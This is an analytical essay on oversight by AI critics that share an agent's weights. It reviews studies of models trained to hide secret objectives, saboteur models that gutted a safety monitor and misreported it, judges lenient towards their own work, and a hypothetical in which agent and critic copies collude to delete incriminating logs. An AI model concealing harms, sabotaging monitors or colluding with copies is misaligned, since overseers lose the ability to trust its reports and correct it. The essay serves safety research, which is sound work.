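A secret in the agent's instructions is easy to remove from the conversation that a critic sees, but a secret in the weights is part of every copy. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have a secret in its weights. The model first read artificial documents about 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI responses, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. It was then trained to exploit these biases, and finally to hide that it was doing so.

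Before the last stage, an automated questioner could easily get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards, the model almost never did, even when the questioner knew the secret or could write the beginning of the model's reply. One pattern in its activations still appeared when it exploited a bias, such as by adding an unnecessary film recommendation. The pattern also appeared when the model read the documents about the biases, which suggests that it had connected its behavior with those documents. In the original Llama model, however, the same pattern responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and Sheshadri and colleagues aren't sure that finding it would have led an auditor to the secret.

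One of their tests resembled asking a copy for a critique. The model had to continue a text about an assistant that put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, starting with the cause of this behaviour. Before the training in concealment, the model blamed the way AI systems are trained and scored. Afterwards, it wrote that the assistant was trying to satisfy its users. In an earlier version of the audit with a different model, prompts of this kind had revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples, but in the replication they almost never did.

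This is a serious problem for a critic that shares the agent's weights, because the critic can inherit the agent's habit of concealment along with its knowledge. But the researchers had trained the model specifically to resist questions about its objective, and did not then reward it for exposing that objective. Further training as a critic might undo the habit.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested an easier case. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to hide it from auditors. When someone asked one of them to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, it emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns and reported that it had "simplified" the detector. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all three saboteurs and cleared two harmless models.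 Working alone, the automated auditor identified only one saboteur. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its reports on individual conversations, but left this out of its overall summaries for the other two saboteurs.

The researchers also measured sabotage using the model they had trained the saboteurs from, so the critic was a near-copy of the saboteurs. It found clear sabotage in some of the saboteurs' responses and none in the harmless models' responses. When it looked for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, it flagged some harmless work too. The study has no record of what each saboteur expected from each action, so it's impossible to calculate what share of the foreseen consequences the near-copy missed.

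### What a confession and a critique can each reach

An agent that confesses in the same conversation can draw on everything it computed during the task, including considerations it never wrote down. For example, it can report that it redrew a random sample until an embarrassing server dropped out, which a copy couldn't tell from the final list alone. Barak and colleagues consider this access a possible advantage of confessions over a separate monitor, but they haven't yet tested whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own work than about another model's.

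A critic in a fresh context has no stake in the proposal. It can find harms that the agent overlooked and read documents that the agent never opened. If the agent makes an honest mistake about the logs, its confession will repeat the mistake, but a copy that has the auditors' notice might correct it. Designers could give the critic the agent's confession to check, though the critic might then concentrate on the problems that the agent chose to mention.

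### An experiment that would test the claim

None of these studies records that an agent foresaw a harm and then rewards a copy for finding it. An experiment could do this in five steps:

1. Write many tasks like the log example, in which a document implies that a profitable action will cause harm. For each, prepare a harmless version that differs only in that document.
2. Train the agent with an overseer who tends to reject proposals that come with bad news. The agent then has a reason to conceal harms without an instruction to do so, which a critic could simply read.
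3. Save the agent's reasoning, and save its session just before it makes the proposal. In a separate continuation of that session, ask how likely the harm is. Count the harm as foreseen only if the reasoning had already predicted it, because the question itself could prompt the agent to think of it.
4. Train a copy as a critic on some kinds of harm, and reward it for flaws that the overseer accepts. Test it on other kinds, so that it can't succeed just by learning to mention audits.
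5. Among the harms that the agent foresaw and left out, measure the share that the critic names.

That share would be hard to interpret without comparisons:

| Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The same copy before its training as a critic | How much the reward for finding flaws adds |
| A different model of similar ability with the same training | Whether sharing the agent's weights helps |
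| The critic with and without the relevant document | How much it depends on local facts |
| The critic with and without the agent's reasoning | How much it can recover from the action alone |
| The agent itself, asked to confess | What the overseer loses by asking a copy |
| The harmless version of each task | How often the critic invents the harm |

Suppose the agent conceals a foreseen harm in 200 tasks. The trained copy names the harm in 120 of them, and the same copy before training names it in 80. A different model with the same training names it in 110. The reward has raised the copy's share from 40% to 60%, while sharing weights with the agent seems to add only 5 percentage points. With 200 tasks, two equally good critics could easily differ by that much by chance. The researchers would need about 800 concealed harms for each critic to clearly distinguish a 5-point difference from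 chance, or fewer if they compared the critics task by task.

Researchers should also measure how often the critic names harms that the agent hadn't foreseen. If it finds these much more often than harms the agent concealed in similar tasks, the agent is probably choosing or presenting its actions in ways that hide the harm. When the critic misses a harm, the researchers could ask it directly how likely that harm is. A high estimate would mean that the critic knew of the harm but left it out of its critique, although the question might again have given it the idea.

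In a final stage, the researchers would train the agent and the critic together and repeat the measurements. The critic might then report fewer harms either because the agent had become safer or because it had moved to harms the critic misses, so the researchers would have to keep checking the agent's foresight separately. They would also have to leave the agent's reasoning out of the reward, because an agent that loses reward for writing about a harm may learn to stop writing about it.

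## Errors that both copies miss

When neither the agent nor the critic mentions a harm, the overseer can't tell whether the agent concealed it or never thought of it. A shared blind spot is a flaw that both copies fail to notice because of their common weights or training. But the copies can also miss a harm when only one is blind to it, or when both notice the effect and don't consider it a problem.

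### Three ways to miss the failed audit

Even if both instances have the auditors' notice in their files, the overseer could still hear nothing about the audit, for any of three reasons.

**Neither instance foresees the harm.** The notice might ask for "operational records", and neither instance realises that this includes server logs, because few texts in their shared training data used the phrase that way. The company fails its audit because of the agent's mistake. But the agent foresaw no harm and concealed nothing, so the case doesn't count against the claim that a critic will reveal what the agent foresaw.

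**The agent foresees a harm that the critic never investigates.** The agent compares the dates in the notice with its thirty-day limit and works out that the logs will be gone. The critic spends its effort checking whether the change would break the company's security alerts, and never opens the notice. This failure matters most for the proposal because the agent has concealed a harm and the critic has not exposed it.

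**Both copies foresee the effect but don't count it as a harm.** Training may have led the model to treat a failed audit as a formality that companies sort out afterwards. Neither the agent nor the critic then sees a reason to mention it. They aren't hiding it on purpose, but the overseer would want to know, so the failed audit is still a concealed consequence of the kind the critic is meant to reveal. More training may not help, because the overseer can only reward the critiques it receives, and a critic that never mentions audits won't learn that the overseer cares about them.

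### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose the agent and the critic each miss a share m of all flaws. If their misses were independent, both would miss m² of them. In practice, a flaw that one reviewer misses is often one that the other misses too. The correlation ρ measures this tendency: it is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two reviewers miss exactly the same flaws. The share that both miss is

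m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 0.3, the probability that both reviewers miss an error is 9% at ρ = 0, about 22% at ρ = 0.6 and 30% at ρ = 1, where the second reviewer catches no errors that the first missed.

By the same formula, the critic misses a share m + ρ(1 − m) of the flaws that the agent missed, but only m(1 − ρ) of those that the agent noticed.

| Correlation ρ | Flaws that both miss | Critic's misses among flaws the agent missed | Critic's misses among flaws the agent noticed |
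|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 51% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 72% | 12% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 0% |

A high correlation therefore makes the critic worse at catching the agent's mistakes but better at exposing what the agent knew. At ρ = 0.6, the critic catches only 28% of the flaws that the agent missed, but 88% of those the agent noticed. This supports using a copy in the proposal, where the purpose is to reveal harms the agent foresaw.

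The 88% figure doesn't hold if the agent chose the action for its hidden side effects. The advantage also disappears when both instances dismiss an effect as unimportant. In the formula, that effect counts as a flaw both instances missed, so a higher correlation between them makes it more likely that nobody reports it.

### Same-model and cross-model review

Few experiments have given the same work to a copy of its author and to a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help* reports one that used the 30 texts and 150 planted errors described earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the texts. Song ran 900 review sessions with Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models as reviewers.

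One review by a fresh copy of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by fresh copies of Claude. The difference is larger than chance would easily explain. But the GPT-5.4 review in this pair alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews also did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of 145 errors against 82, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, so the experiment can't show that the improvement came from using a different model.

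In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Both missed 65 errors, while two independent reviewers with the same scores would both have missed about 54. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.31. Copies of Claude overlapped more with each other than with other models. On average, two fresh Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either had found, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer. Part of this difference may reflect how many errors each model found.

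According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had planted the errors, on instruction and in separate sessions. An instance of the model therefore knew of each error when writing it, yet a fresh copy found only 27% of them on average. GPT-5.4, with the same instructions, found 40%. This test is a little closer to the two-copy proposal than most tests with planted flaws. The result is not encouraging, but the copies had received no special training or reward for finding such errors.

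Song also acknowledges several weaknesses in the data:

- The Claude reviews survive only as files that another session transcribed, so nobody can check them against the model's original output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and describes the remaining Claude records as unverified.
- A program decided whether a review had found an error, and it could give credit for naming the right line without identifying the problem. Nobody audited its decisions.
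- The texts were in Korean. In the first run, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English, and the program may have given these too little credit.
- The 56.7% comes from one of the best pairings. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 45% and 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews between 30% and 43%.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* shows more clearly how much the reviewer's ability matters. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried every combination of writer and reviewer for two models on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run code, and had to return a final program.

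| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 failed on 33 problems at first, and a second instance of GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of those drafts, so most of the failures were not blind spots in the model's weights. Claude failed on ten problems. A second instance of Claude repaired three of them and GPT-5.5 also repaired three, so some of the rest may have been too hard for either model. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude checked its work more thoroughly the first time, which would fit with its taking more than twice as long per problem.

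When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 of the 106 that worked (12%). In the examples that the researchers read, it tended to throw away a sound approach and start again. The instructions may have encouraged this, since the reviewer always had to submit a program and couldn't just approve the draft. A critic in the two-copy proposal only comments, and the overseer can ignore a bad comment. Still, if a weaker critic convinced the overseer that 12% of sound actions were flawed, that would be slightly worse than the 10% in the earlier reward example.

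The study covers one pair of models on short, self-contained problems. Claude was the stronger programmer, so Xiang and colleagues could not separate the effect of who reviews whom from that of the difference in ability.

### Mistakes that models from different companies share

A different model helps to catch the agent's mistakes only if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers from more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models agreed on their errors more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture.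 Accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies.

These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong together, so they can't replace ρ in the formula. Shared mistakes can make review fail, because a judge that checks an answer against its own beliefs will accept a wrong answer if it holds the same false belief. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models in this way, especially models from the judge's own company.

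In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) made allowance for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. The researchers therefore measured

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

using the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers. This is 0 for unrelated models and rises as they make more of the same mistakes. Among 130 models, it was higher for the more capable ones, even between models from different developers. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

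Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The effect remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They warn that their results are correlations and that they had to measure similarity on multiple-choice questions instead of free text.

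More recent models also tend to be wrong on the same questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly about 92% of the time on a general test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated with each other (0.42) as Gemini models were among themselves (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a smaller, openly available one was only 0.07.

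Adding more critics doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n correlated ones is roughly

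n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives 2.2 for these nine, and could never exceed 2.6 however many similar judges one added. For a group of critics, though, the number of votes matters less than the chance that nobody speaks up, because a single good warning may be enough. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. With independent errors, this should have happened less than once.

### Whether copies share more errors than other models

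The closest thing to a comparison between copies is a pair of small Qwen judges studied by Hossain and colleagues. The two started from the same weights and had the same further training, except for the random seed, which controls chance events during training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models in the group. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, compared 21 combinations of models and prompts and reported a correlation of 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families.

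In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was in general and how convincing each model's errors were. A model may accept its own wrong answers because it still holds the false belief behind them, or because it is lenient towards its own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checkers also accept more wrong solutions from models that resemble them, including models from other families.

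The pattern has exceptions. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on difficult open-ended mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at detecting errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 was also worst at detecting errors in Gemini's solutions rather than its own. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, couldn't identify the stronger models' errors at all.

Most of these results concern questions with known answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to testing predictions of consequences because it examines forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models' forecasting errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear that models from different companies would overlook the same harms, because an error here is the difference between the forecast and what happened. When an unlikely event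 occurs, every sensible forecaster makes a large error in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a blind spot. Some models may also have seen the outcomes during training.

There is some evidence that models also share views about what counts as a harm. On a set of human preferences about safety, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 agreed with the reference answers only 71% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. A majority vote among them agreed 68% of the time. If people rejected a response because of some risk and all three models preferred it, the models may have recognised the risk but given it less weight. Some of the reference answers could also be wrong. Either way, a developer who replaces the copy with another company's model can't assume that the new model will share the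 overseer's priorities.

### What a different critic gains and loses

Suppose the agent notices 700 of 1,000 harms. A copy and a different model are equally able, so each would also notice 700. If we use the correlations from *SynthAVE* purely as an illustration, the correlation with the agent (ρ) is 0.53 for the copy and 0.34 for the other model.

| Critic | Caught among the 700 the agent noticed | Caught among the 300 the agent missed |
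|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | 601 | 99 |
| Different model of equal ability | 561 | 139 |

The different model catches 40 more of the harms that the agent missed and 40 fewer of those it noticed. If the agent discloses the harms it noticed, the different model is the better choice, because only the missed harms remain to be found. But if the agent conceals everything it noticed, the copy is better at exposing those harms. These figures again don't account for how the agent selects its actions, and the real correlations for harmful consequences are unknown.

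A different model can easily lose its advantage over a copy if it is less capable. If it misses about 42% of the harms instead of 30%, and its correlation with the agent stays at 0.34, then it and the agent together miss as many harms as the agent and its copy would. Gaps of this size do occur. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 24% of the planted errors when it had the same instructions as the fresh copy of Claude, which found 27%. GPT-5.4 found 40%. The very low correlation Hossain and colleagues found between leading and small models therefore isn't a reason to use a small model as the only critic. For the most capable agents, there may be no equally capable model from another company.

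A different model may also lack knowledge that the agent has. Claude's copies did better than any other reviewer on programs that Claude had written, but the other models did better on documents. Song suggests that the copies understood how Claude structures code, but this is a guess. Reviewers from other companies also raised objections because of gaps in their knowledge. A keyword search classed 187 of their 1,995 false alarms as objections of this kind, and in most of those the reviewer claimed that a Claude tool or feature didn't exist. In the log example, a critic unfamiliar with the company's cloud service might object that the retention setting doesn't exist and overlook the audit.

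An overseer with enough money could use both the copy, mainly to expose what the agent knew, and the other model, mainly to find what the agent had overlooked. A third model seems to add little, since it raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0% in Song's first run. Goel and colleagues found that a stronger model trained on a weaker one's answers improved more if the two had made different mistakes to begin with. An agent might also learn in the same way from a different critic about harms it could not previously foresee, though the experiment used ordinary language tasks and did not involve reviewing actions.

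Developers could plant known harms to measure ρ for their own agent and critic, but an average over all tasks can hide a kind of harm that both miss. Two critics might make nearly independent errors on most tasks and still both fail whenever a harm involves auditors. Hossain and colleagues demonstrated something similar with ten judges, made by giving each of five small models two different prompts. They changed the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias was often wrong together. The majority was then wrong more often, but the measured correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Measuring ρ separately for each kind of harm would be more informative.

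If the critic tends not to look where the agent looked, giving several copies different assignments is an easier remedy. Song tried this on two software libraries, asking three models to review each one as an attacker, a defender and a system designer. When the same model took two roles, on average only 23% of the problems reported in either role were reported in both. When two different models took the same role, the overlap was 15%. Nobody checked whether the reported problems were real, so some of the variety may be false alarms. But a copy told to check the company's legal and contractual duties would be much more likely to open the auditors' notice.

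Giving the critic a new role or using a different model may not help if every critic considers the failed audit a formality. The overseer could instead ask the critic to list the action's effects, including those it doesn't object to. Even a critic that saw nothing wrong could then alert the overseer by reporting that eleven months of logs will be gone before the auditors arrive. But such lists would be long, and the overseer would have to recognise the one effect that matters.

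## Leniency of a model towards its own work

A critic can predict that the company will fail its audit and still give the log proposal a low risk score. It may have learned to treat audits as a formality, or it may be lenient because the proposal is its own work or resembles its own work. An overseer who acts on the score would approve the proposal even though the critic had found the harm.

### Recognition, preference and attribution

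Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-recognition as a model's ability to tell its own outputs from texts by people or other models, and self-preference as its tendency to favour its own outputs. By "own" they mean only that the same underlying model produced the text, and they don't claim that a model has any notion of itself. A model can show self-preference without self-recognition. For example, it might favour a log proposal because the wording is familiar, without being able to identify the author. In their tests, though, models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

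Self-preference can be justified, because a strong model's answers are often better than the ones they are compared with. Differences in quality can't explain self-attribution bias, which is a difference between two ratings of the same action. Khullar and colleagues measured it by changing only where the action appeared in the conversation.

### The same action in different conversations

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of them. In one task, the models wrote patches (small changes to code) for real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, then rated how correct the patches were. The software's own tests showed which patches worked.

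The researchers summarised the ratings with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect rater gets 1.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| In a fresh context, with the patch in the user's message | 0.99 | 1 |
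| In the response that produced the patch | 0.89 | 11 |
| In the next turn of the same conversation | 0.92 | 8 |

The ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart by score. If all ratings had risen equally, a developer could have compensated by requiring a higher score.

To test judgments about safety, the researchers planted comments in the code that encouraged the model to write something insecure, such as a database query that an attacker could exploit. They kept the cases where the model complied, then asked it to rate the risk and decide whether to approve the patch. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely. Suppose a critic in a fresh context approves 10% of unsafe patches and objects to the other 90%. If its approval rate rose fivefold to 50%, it would object to only 50%. If the overseer believed half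 of its objections, the chance of exposure would fall from 45% to 25%. In the earlier reward example, an agent that risks only its reward is deterred only when the chance of exposure is above 40%.

Some individual ratings changed much more. In a simulated company, an assistant that was about to be replaced could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context and 0 when the disclosure was part of its own conversation. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

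The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch into the conversation as if the rater had written it, AUROC stayed at 0.99. Seven of the ten models rated essays they hadn't written as more harmful when the conversation presented the essays as their own. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own answers. They also warn that a developer who tests a reviewer only on stored examples from other sources may miss the bias.

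Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer sometimes weakened the bias, but not always. The added reasoning may have weakened it by making the situation less like the one in which the model had chosen the action.

The tasks were short, so it is unclear how strong the bias would be after a session of several hundred steps. Code correctness was also the only main setting with an objective check on the ratings. Still, the results are a reason not to have the agent review its proposal in the same conversation, even though doing so is convenient and can save computation by reusing earlier work. An agent that confesses in the same conversation may show the same bias when judging how serious a problem is. The bias can occur even if a model isn't deliberately protecting its copy.

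### Telling the model whose work it is

In the two-copy proposal, the critic might know or guess that it is reviewing a copy's work. Khullar and colleagues tested the effect of such knowledge by telling a model, in a fresh context, that either it or another model had written the insecure patch it was rating. Stating authorship had little effect by itself, as each model's average ratings under these descriptions typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

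*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Ten newer models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Calling a selection "your own" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its average score by 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The true source made no significant difference. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's, and six models did both.

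The two results are closer than they look. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Judgments of story selections also depend more on taste than judgments of insecure code do. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility scores.

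Anthropic has tested for this leniency because it often uses Claude models to review the behaviour of other Claude models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes giving graders artificial records of an agent at work. In some records, the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading a user or giving itself more permissions. Anthropic told the graders that either Claude or another company's model had produced the record. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it was told the agent was Claude, especially if its instructions reminded it that it was Claude too. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10. For an early version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1, which could have been chance.

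A smaller test in *The Quiet Bundling* also found no favouritism. Two coding agents rated 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned authors, and neither gave higher ratings to code attributed to its own company's model.

These tests suggest that developers don't need to worry much about a critic learning that a copy wrote the action. They could just not tell the critic who wrote it. Saying that another model wrote it might make some critics stricter, but it could also lower their ratings of sound actions.

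### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

A related effect appears when a model has to correct an error instead of rating an action. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In a simple case, the text claimed that 1 + 1 = 3. The model corrected the user but ended its own answer without a correction. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

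1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's answer) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is the model's, the blind spot is 65%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. This kind of blind spot differs from a shared one because the model has the knowledge to correct the error.

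Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to training data that contains finished answers but hardly any examples of someone noticing and correcting a mistake. Training one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

That last result may be consistent with Khullar and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Correcting a sum while still working on the answer is a different task from judging the risk of a finished action, and a model could be good at the first but still lenient in the second.

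The 64.5% figure is also weak evidence of how often a model overlooks its own mistakes, because Tsui inserted the errors. He also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. A fresh context can therefore help a model catch some errors it had let through, but most still went uncorrected, perhaps because the models didn't know enough to correct them.

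### Whether self-preference survives better controls

A critic in a fresh context doesn't see the action as part of its own conversation, but it may still recognise the style or find the wording familiar. If models strongly favour their own writing for these reasons, starting a new session won't be enough to remove this leniency.

Early measurements probably exaggerated this preference. A model that answered a difficult question incorrectly may still not understand it when judging, and may choose its own answer over a correct one by guesswork. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally poor one from another model. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference.

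On a set of general requests, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of winning, which was 6.8 percentage points higher than the result for other models' inferior answers. Across the earlier experiments they repeated, the researchers attribute an average of about 90% of the measured preference to judges' uncertainty, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

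On the same requests, the remaining preference was larger in the larger Qwen2.5 models. The three smallest showed none, but the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights favoured their own inferior answers by 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. These models are old and this is only one set of requests, so the increase may not continue in newer models. Still, the result means that one can't assume the problem disappears as models improve.

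Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference when their newer models rated story selections without labels. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, but some of those selections were better. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own selections more than a point higher than the others, and nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average preference was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. With those two included, the preference was 0.18 points in one analysis but was not significant in another that let the effect vary between judges.

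The selections contained only sentences from a common list, none written by the models. A simple program could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the models had recognisable habits. Familiar choices alone didn't make the judges lenient, but a proposal written in the model's usual style would contain many more clues to who wrote it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the responses and the data used to train the judge can both influence self-preference.

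### What a fresh context leaves

Moving the review to a separate instance removes most of the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. In the fresh context, the models were still rating their own patches, which may have contained signs of their style, and they ranked working and failing patches in the right order 99% of the time. But this measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the ratings. A critic that scored the risk of all its copy's actions one point too low would have the same AUROC, and could still let a harmful action through if the overseer blocked only actions above a fixed risk score.

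No direct test settles whether such leniency remains when a model recognises its own style in a proposed action. Anthropic deliberately avoided the question by having a different model produce the records, so that graders would respond only to the stated author. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists no separate test of self-preference. Its main behavioural audit covered about 3,200 sessions, with Mythos 5 as the judge. One score measured "self-serving bias", meaning unprompted favourable treatment of the model itself or its developer, but it applied to Opus 5's behaviour, not to Mythos 5's leniency towards a related model.

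Developers could test for remaining leniency by having a different model reword the agent's proposals without changing the actions, then comparing the critic's ratings of the two versions. Rewording could also reduce the leniency, although a careless paraphrase might remove the detail that reveals the harm.

The bias can return if developers share the agent's reasoning by restoring its session, because the critic then reviews the work in the same conversation. Developers can avoid this by putting the same record in a user's message in a new session. The critic can then read about the audit without appearing to have already committed to deleting the logs.

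A lenient score does less damage if the overseer also reads the critique, but reading it doesn't help if the critic considered the problem too minor to mention. Rewarding the critic for pointing out flaws that the overseer accepts as real should discourage such omissions. The judges in these experiments weren't trained this way, so the results don't show how lenient a trained critic would be.

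## The argument that copies will collude

A critic may underrate a harm out of leniency, but it might also stay silent on purpose so that the harmful action goes ahead. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to protect each other in this way, and two copies of one model seem especially likely to have the same goals.

A model is unlikely to want a company to fail its audit. But suppose the old logs also show that an earlier instance of the model read files without permission, and that the model wants its instances to keep this access. The agent proposes deleting logs older than thirty days and mentions only the savings. The critic works out that this will destroy the evidence, which it also wants. It points out a small error in the savings estimate and recommends approval.

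The argument that copies will behave like this has five premises:

1. The model has a goal beyond its reward.
2. The goal concerns the world and not "my own reward", so both copies want the same outcome.
3. The critic expects the agent to be a copy.
4. The copies can coordinate without talking, because alike reasoning leads to alike choices.
5. Training as a critic has not removed the disposition to stay silent.

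People can find each premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 33%. If each has a 50% chance, that falls to 3%.

### A goal beyond the reward

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether a model might scheme, meaning perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith's main reason for concern is that many goals could lead a capable model to scheme, because power helps with most long-term goals, whereas the goals that would make a model perform well without scheming are much more specific. Training that selects only for performance could therefore produce a schemer.

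Carlsmith points out, however, that training may also select against schemers. A schemer has to do extra reasoning about its long-term plan, which may lower its performance. Before a model understands that it is in training, pursuing a goal that conflicts with the reward will lower its reward, so training will tend to remove that goal. A schemer's plan may also fail because training can keep changing its goals even while it behaves well.

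He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks. This is his personal estimate from 2023, and he expects the risk to rise with more powerful models.

A modest wish to keep access to some files would be enough for copies to collude over the logs, even without a plan to gain power over people, though the critic's reward could more easily outweigh a modest wish. The goal must extend beyond the current session, because a model that cares only about its present task has no reason to protect evidence that might matter next month. Karnofsky (2022), in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, lists such short-sighted systems among the ways to make AI safer, but he expects systems without these limits to be more useful eventually. Companies that want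 agents to run long projects have a reason to train them towards distant goals.

### What the goal is about

Two copies of an agent can have the same goal but need different outcomes to achieve it. If the goal is "I get a high reward", "I" refers to a different instance in each copy, and under a zero-sum rule one copy can gain only if the other loses. But if the goal is "this evidence no longer exists", deleting the evidence achieves it for both copies.

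Training on reward might make the first kind of goal more likely, but a model with that goal might count its copies' rewards as its own. Carlsmith considers a related possibility, that an AI might help a later version of itself, despite their different goals, because that version would still be "me". He sees no strong reason to expect this particular goal, and warns against drawing conclusions from how people feel about their future selves.

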